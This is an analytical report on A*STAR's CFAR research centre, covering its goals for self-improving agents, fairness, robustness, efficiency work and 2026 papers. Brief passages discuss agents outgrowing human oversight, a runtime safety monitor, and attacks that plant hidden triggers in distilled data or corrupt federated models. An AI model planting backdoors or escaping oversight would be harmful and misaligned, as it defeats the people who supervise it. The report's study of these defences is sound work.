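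The aim has still grown since 2022, when A*STAR described artificial general intelligence as making AI "think and reason in a more human-like fashion" and cope with unexpected situations. CFAR now wants "self-improving" systems, including teams of agents that work as an organisation does. In practice this may be fairly modest. A*STAR's September 2026 vacancy for an agent researcher described agents that improve "through execution, feedback, and interaction", which could simply mean revising a plan after it fails. The demonstration on the pillar's page is a tool for editing 3D models, which is useful to game designers but far from superintelligence.

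CFAR has partly explained how it would keep such systems safe. It says they should remain controllable, preserve human oversight, and check their reasoning and behaviour before acting. The approval steps and reversible actions planned under trustworthy AI would also help. These are sensible measures for today's agents.

They are less convincing for a system more capable than its supervisors. An agent that checks its own work may repeat the mistake that caused the problem, and one with the wrong goal may check its plan against that goal. One CFAR project uses a formal check, a compiler that rejects badly formed plans, but a well-formed plan can still be harmful.

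A*STAR's statements about goals are also in some tension. The page on artificial general intelligence says agents should have the autonomy "to set their own goals", while the newer page says systems should stay "aligned with human goals". These are compatible if the agent chooses only the intermediate steps towards something a person has asked for, but A*STAR does not state that limit.

Neither pillar's description includes a level of capability at which CFAR would pause, or an argument that people could still oversee an agent whose work they could no longer check. CFAR's scientists may have views on both. The closest topic in the published agenda is how to prevent "erosion of the judgement that oversight depends on", which concerns people becoming worse at supervision rather than AI becoming too capable to supervise.

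## How far does CFAR's research match its stated aims?

CFAR's recent research covers all of its stated aims, but unevenly. Its scientists have published careful work on fairness and a good deal on making data use and training more efficient. On resilience, they have done more to help models withstand attacks than recover from failures. Just under a fifth of the centre's papers at ICML 2026, a leading machine-learning conference, were about safety or trustworthiness.

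### Fairness without group labels

A bank needs to know applicants' race to check its loan model for racial bias, but privacy rules may stop it from collecting that information. *Alpha and Prejudice* (Li, Yao et al., 2024) proposes a way to train a fairer model without it. Four of the paper's six authors, including Tsang, were at CFAR.

The researchers judge a model by its accuracy for the group it serves worst, an idea they take from the philosopher John Rawls, who gave priority to the worst-off. In an invented example, a model assesses 100 loan applicants and is right about 81 of the 90 people in the larger group and 6 of the 10 in the smaller one. Its overall accuracy is 87% and its worst-group accuracy is 60%. They measure unfairness by the gap between these two figures, here 27 points, which would be zero for an ideally fair model.

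If nobody knows who the ten are, the method needs only their share of the data, α, which here is 10%. It finds the ten applicants with the largest loss, a number for how wrong a prediction is. No other ten people can have a higher average loss than these. So for N applicants and any group that makes up at least a share α of them,

average loss of the group ≤ (ℓ₁ + ℓ₂ + … + ℓₘ) / m, where m = αN and ℓ₁, ℓ₂, … are the losses from largest to smallest.

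Reducing the right-hand side therefore limits how badly the model can do on the hidden group.

The paper suggests using coin flips to estimate α, the true share of women. Each person flips a coin in private and, on tails, gives their true sex. On heads they flip again, answering "female" for heads and "male" for tails. If β is the share of "female" answers, then α = 2β − ½, so 35% "female" answers would imply that 20% are women. Nobody can tell whether a particular answer is true. This gives differential privacy with ε = ln 3, so the limit e^ε is 3.

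Training only on the worst tenth would waste most of the data. Earlier methods kept all the examples but usually gave more weight to those with larger losses. Li and colleagues object that an example can have a large loss and still teach the model nothing. Their method, intrinsic reweighting, uses gradients, which show how changing the model's parameters would change its loss on an example. It works in four steps:

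1. Compute the loss and gradient for each example in a batch.
2. Average the gradients of the examples with the largest losses, taking a share α of the batch.
3. Weight every example by how closely its gradient points in the same direction as that average (technically, their dot product), and set negative weights to zero.
4. Scale the weights to add up to one, then update the model.

So an example with a small loss can still count heavily if learning from it would help the worst-off group. The paper tests the method on four standard data sets, grouping people by sex and age in the CelebA photographs and by sex and race in the other three. The table gives worst-group accuracy, averaged over ten runs.

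| Data set and prediction | Smallest group (α) | Loss-based weights | Intrinsic reweighting | Trained with group labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult: income above US$50,000 | 4.78% | 76.9% | 79.8% | 81.2% |
| Law School: passing the bar exam | 2.74% | 75.9% | 77.4% | 78.7% |
| COMPAS: reoffending | 9.46% | 56.4% | 64.6% | 63.9% |
| CelebA: hair colour | 7.23% | 90.3% | 91.1% | 91.6% |

The new method beat the best earlier one on all four and came close to a method that was given everyone's group. But the improvement was large only on COMPAS, where the model was still wrong about a third of the time. Accuracy can also make a model look better than it is. About four in five people in the Adult data earn less than the threshold, so a model that always predicted a low income would be right about 80% of the time. The paper therefore also uses the F1 score, which penalises both false alarms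 and missed cases. The worst group's F1 score rose from 0.41 to 0.50, which is a clear improvement but still not high.

A more practical weakness is that these experiments calculated α from the true group labels, not from coin flips. For a group as small as the one in the Law School data, a coin-flip survey of 1,000 people would have a standard error of about 2.8 percentage points, as large as the group's share itself. Reducing the error to 0.3 points would take about 100,000 people. Overestimating α breaks the inequality above, and underestimating it concentrates training on too few examples.

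Equal accuracy also does not guarantee equal treatment. A bank could decide correctly for 90% of each group, while its mistakes are mostly wrongful refusals for one group and wrongful approvals for the other. Calculating a gradient for every example takes a lot of computation in large networks, so the researchers used only the last few layers for CelebA. A*STAR reported in *F(AI)rness without the full picture* (2026) that the team was working to reduce this computation and hoped to work more closely with policymakers on measuring who is worst off.

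### Withstanding attacks and recovering from change

CFAR's work on robustness includes a defence for models that match pictures with text. A model such as CLIP can classify an image without special training by comparing it with captions like "a photo of a dog" and choosing the closest. An attacker can alter the pixels so that the model chooses the wrong caption.

*Self-Calibrated Consistency can Fight Back for Adversarial Robustness in Vision-Language Models* (Liu, Du and colleagues, 2025) presents a defence that runs while the model is in use and needs no retraining. One part pushes the model's representation of the image away from the wrong captions it most resembles. The other makes several altered views of the image, such as crops, and corrects the prediction so that it stays stable across them. This can help because an attack tuned to one set of pixels often works less well on a changed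 copy. In tests on 22 benchmarks, the defence consistently improved robustness, with little loss of accuracy on ordinary images. It also worked with BioMedCLIP, a model for biomedical images.

A defence like this is easy to add to an existing model. Its hardest test is an attacker who knows how it works and designs an attack to get past it, so it would probably protect a model less in practice than its gains against standard attacks suggest.

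In CFAR's terms, this makes a model safe rather than resilient, because the model withstands an attack but learns nothing from it. Some newer papers are closer to recovery. One covers DySD, a method for speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts the next few words and a large model checks them. When developers update the large model, the small one's drafts become less useful. DySD updates the small model during use, without a separate round of retraining, and makes text generation 1.6 to 2 times as fast, according to A*STAR CFAR's *12 Papers Accepted at EMNLP 2026*. The recovery is mainly in speed, since the large model still checks the drafts.

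Another method, VILA, helps an image model learn new categories over time. It combines features adapted to the new task with features from a frozen copy of the original model, as described in A*STAR CFAR's *28 Papers Accepted at ICML 2026*. This is continual learning, one of the original topics under resilient AI. VILA does not solve the harder problem of detecting when a model in use has begun to fail.

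### Smaller data sets and cheaper training

CFAR still does a lot of research on efficiency, although sustainable AI no longer has its own pillar. *Dataset Color Quantization* (Yu, Xiao et al., 2026) presents a way to compress a collection of training images by reducing the number of colours. All five authors were CFAR scientists or current or former CFAR students.

An uncompressed pixel normally takes 24 bits, enough for 16.7 million colours. A 16-colour palette cuts this to 4 bits, so a 224-by-224-pixel image shrinks from about 150 kilobytes to 25, plus a few bytes for the palette. Earlier methods chose the palette so that a trained model could still recognise the compressed picture. Yu and colleagues choose it so that a new model, trained on the compressed pictures, does well on test images. These goals can conflict. For example, a trained model may recognise a bird from its outline, while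 one still in training may need the subtle colour differences between two species.

This saves storage and makes data sets easier to move. The link to energy is weaker, because the network still processes the same number of images and pixels. Formats such as JPEG already compress image files heavily, so the saving over ordinary files would be less than the sixfold reduction in this example.

Training on fewer images saves computing more directly. At AAAI-26, CFAR's Du Jiawei and colleagues reported that training on half of ImageNet, a large image data set, gave nearly full performance (A*STAR CFAR's *13 Papers Accepted at AAAI-26*). Another approach is distillation, which replaces the original images with a small synthetic set. CFAR's Yang He and colleagues compared distillation with pruning, which discards the less useful images, and found that pruning often did better when the compressed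 set was small.

Other work reduces the memory needed to adapt large language models. Ordinary training runs a model forwards to make a prediction and then backwards to compute gradients, and the backward pass takes a lot of memory. A method called FZOO runs the model only forwards, changing its parameters slightly and measuring the effect on the loss. It therefore needs no more memory than using the model does, and its speed is within an order of magnitude of Adam's, the usual training method, according to A*STAR CFAR's *17 Papers Accepted at ICLR 2026*. FZOO could still be several times slower than Adam, so it may not save electricity even though it saves memory.

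None of the summaries of CFAR's ICML or ICLR papers includes a figure for energy or carbon. Older work addressed energy more directly. A*STAR's research profile of Zhou lists a news item from 13 December 2022 on a compression method that reduced the energy and hardware needs of handheld devices. This was probably EDCompress, an "energy-aware" compression method that he and three colleagues published that year.

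### Funded programmes

Tsang leads the initiative on trustworthy foundation models, which is CFAR's most prominent role in a national programme. A*STAR lists no budget or results for it in his profile. Another project in the wider multimodal programme, Privacy^2, has a grant number that begins with AI Singapore's initials, so AI Singapore probably administers the money. Privacy^2 runs from April 2025 to March 2028, with Zhou as a co-investigator. Its purpose is to adapt language models to particular tasks "without peeking on private data". A hospital, for instance, could then tune a company's model without showing the company its records.

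Several of Tsang's recent papers fit the initiative's subject, though CFAR does not say which grants paid for them. One is on unlearning, which means removing the influence of particular data from a trained model. In models that handle both text and images, erasing unwanted material can damage what the model should keep. The paper's method adjusts the erasing and preserving changes so that they conflict less. Another paper describes a defence against misleading words placed inside a picture. The defence removes the visible text and subtracts its effect on the model's answer.

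Tsang also leads research on trustworthy agentic workflows and "agentic debuggers", presumably tools for finding the step where an AI agent went wrong. PrivAgentFlow, which he co-authored, splits a web agent's task into steps and gives each one a privacy level. An agent booking a medical appointment could search for clinics without access to the patient's identity number, and receive it only when filling in the form.

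*Safety Sidecar*, another of his papers, describes a separate module that monitors an agent as it works, checks its steps against outside evidence and intervenes when one looks unsafe. According to A*STAR CFAR's *7 Papers Accepted at ACL 2026*, the module increased the share of secure solutions across several types of known software flaw. This is a step towards the runtime controls CFAR says it wants, although known flaws in code are much easier to catch than a harmful plan nobody has seen before.

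Zhou leads the deepfake project, Sequential Deepfake Attribution, under an AI Singapore grant that runs from January 2025 to January 2028. Attribution goes further than detection by trying to establish how someone made a fake, such as which tool they used. "Sequential" suggests that the project deals with images or videos that have undergone several successive edits. On his website, Zhou also describes leading an "attack team", which makes deepfakes to test people and detectors, at Singapore's Centre for Advanced Technologies in Online Safety.

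The data-sharing project, Reassemble Data Before Sharing, was meant to develop ways for cloud services to share data without exposing private information. The Digital Trust Centre, which also serves as Singapore's AI Safety Institute, funded it from July 2025 to July 2026. A*STAR CFAR advertised for scientists to work on this project and the deepfake one. Zhou lists the grants and his papers separately, so it is hard to tell what either project has produced.

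Two related papers show that sharing data safely is difficult, because keeping data private can also make tampering harder to spot. Zhou and colleagues found that an attacker could intercept a distilled data set, plant a hidden trigger in it and pass it on without seeing the original data. A study of federated learning co-authored by He Xin, another CFAR scientist, found that a single malicious participant could make the shared model produce harmful answers.

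### The 2026 conference papers

CFAR lists 28 papers at ICML in 2026, 17 at ICLR, 13 at AAAI, 12 at EMNLP and 11 at NeurIPS. Including the smaller conferences on A*STAR's news page, the total is about 117, assuming one paper for each of three notices that give no number.

A*STAR first reported 12 papers at AAAI, and A*STAR CFAR's *27 Papers Accepted at ICML 2026* (2026) gave 27 for ICML. Later lists added one paper to each count, both by Nancy F. Chen, who now leads CFAR's group on ethical and trustworthy AI, and her colleagues. She also co-authored six of the 12 EMNLP papers. CFAR had only three papers at EMNLP a year earlier, according to A*STAR CFAR's *3 Papers Accepted at EMNLP 2025*, so much of the increase probably reflects who now counts as a member of the centre. At NeurIPS the number fell from 14, according to A*STAR CFAR's *14 Papers Accepted at NeurIPS 2025*, to 11.

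The ICML list is the longest, so it is the best one to classify. Five of its 28 papers (18%) have titles about attacks on AI systems, defences against them, unsafe behaviour, privacy or discrimination. Including titles that mention robustness, fairness or uncertainty adds three, for 29%, but one of those is about dividing goods fairly among people and has little to do with trustworthy AI. Also judging by titles, five papers are about compressing data or generating text faster.

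Of the five safety papers, two develop attacks, two look for failures in language models and one, the CLIP study, proposes a defence. Finding weaknesses is a necessary part of safety research. One of these studies is especially relevant to testing because it examines how a model's safety can change during a conversation, which a single-question test would miss.

The result depends on the conference. By the same rule, four of the 12 EMNLP papers qualify, if unlearning counts as privacy. But none of the 77 titles CFAR lists for ICML, ICLR, AAAI, EMNLP and ACL is about a model deceiving its testers or resisting shutdown.

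The closest work to alignment is on training models from human preferences. In a common method, direct preference optimisation, developers train a model to favour the answers people chose more strongly than an older reference model does. If the reference model strongly prefers the wrong answer, the new model can do well enough by comparison that it stops learning too soon. Tsang and colleagues proposed ignoring the reference model in those cases. This helps a model learn the preferences people express, but it would not show whether a model only appears to share them.

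Paper counts don't measure how much CFAR contributed to each paper. Of the CLIP study's eight authors, one was a current CFAR scientist and another a former student. The counts don't measure quality either. The AAAI total includes a software demonstration, and the ACL total includes a paper in Findings, a companion publication to the main conference. Titles are also a rough guide to content, so someone else might classify several of these papers differently.

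### Outside recognition and use

The work has received some outside recognition. ICLR selected a 2024 paper on compressing data sets, by Yang He, Zhou, Tsang and a student, for an oral presentation, which places it in the top 1.2% according to Zhou's website. A team called SingaX, whose result CFAR announced on its news page, came second in a NeurIPS 2025 competition for AI agents that act in physical settings. These judgements of technical quality don't show that the work has made any AI system safer.

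Software is easier for others to adopt than a paper. SpecForge, which Tsang co-authored, is open-source software that any developer can use to train the small drafting models that speed up large ones. CFAR reports that SpecForge makes this training up to 9.9 times as fast and text generation up to 4.48 times as fast.

A*STAR does not mention any use of CFAR's work in Singapore's national AI testing in its article on the fairness method or its 2026 conference lists, though some of the work would suit such testing well. Chen and colleagues took 100 neutral CVs and made 4,100 versions with small cultural clues to ethnicity or sex, covering four ethnicities and two sexes. They tested 18 language models on these CVs and found that the models inferred applicants' ethnicity or sex from details irrelevant to the job, and treated the groups differently. The study was designed for hiring in Singapore,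 so an employer or the AI Safety Institute could use the same approach to check a model before it screens real applicants.
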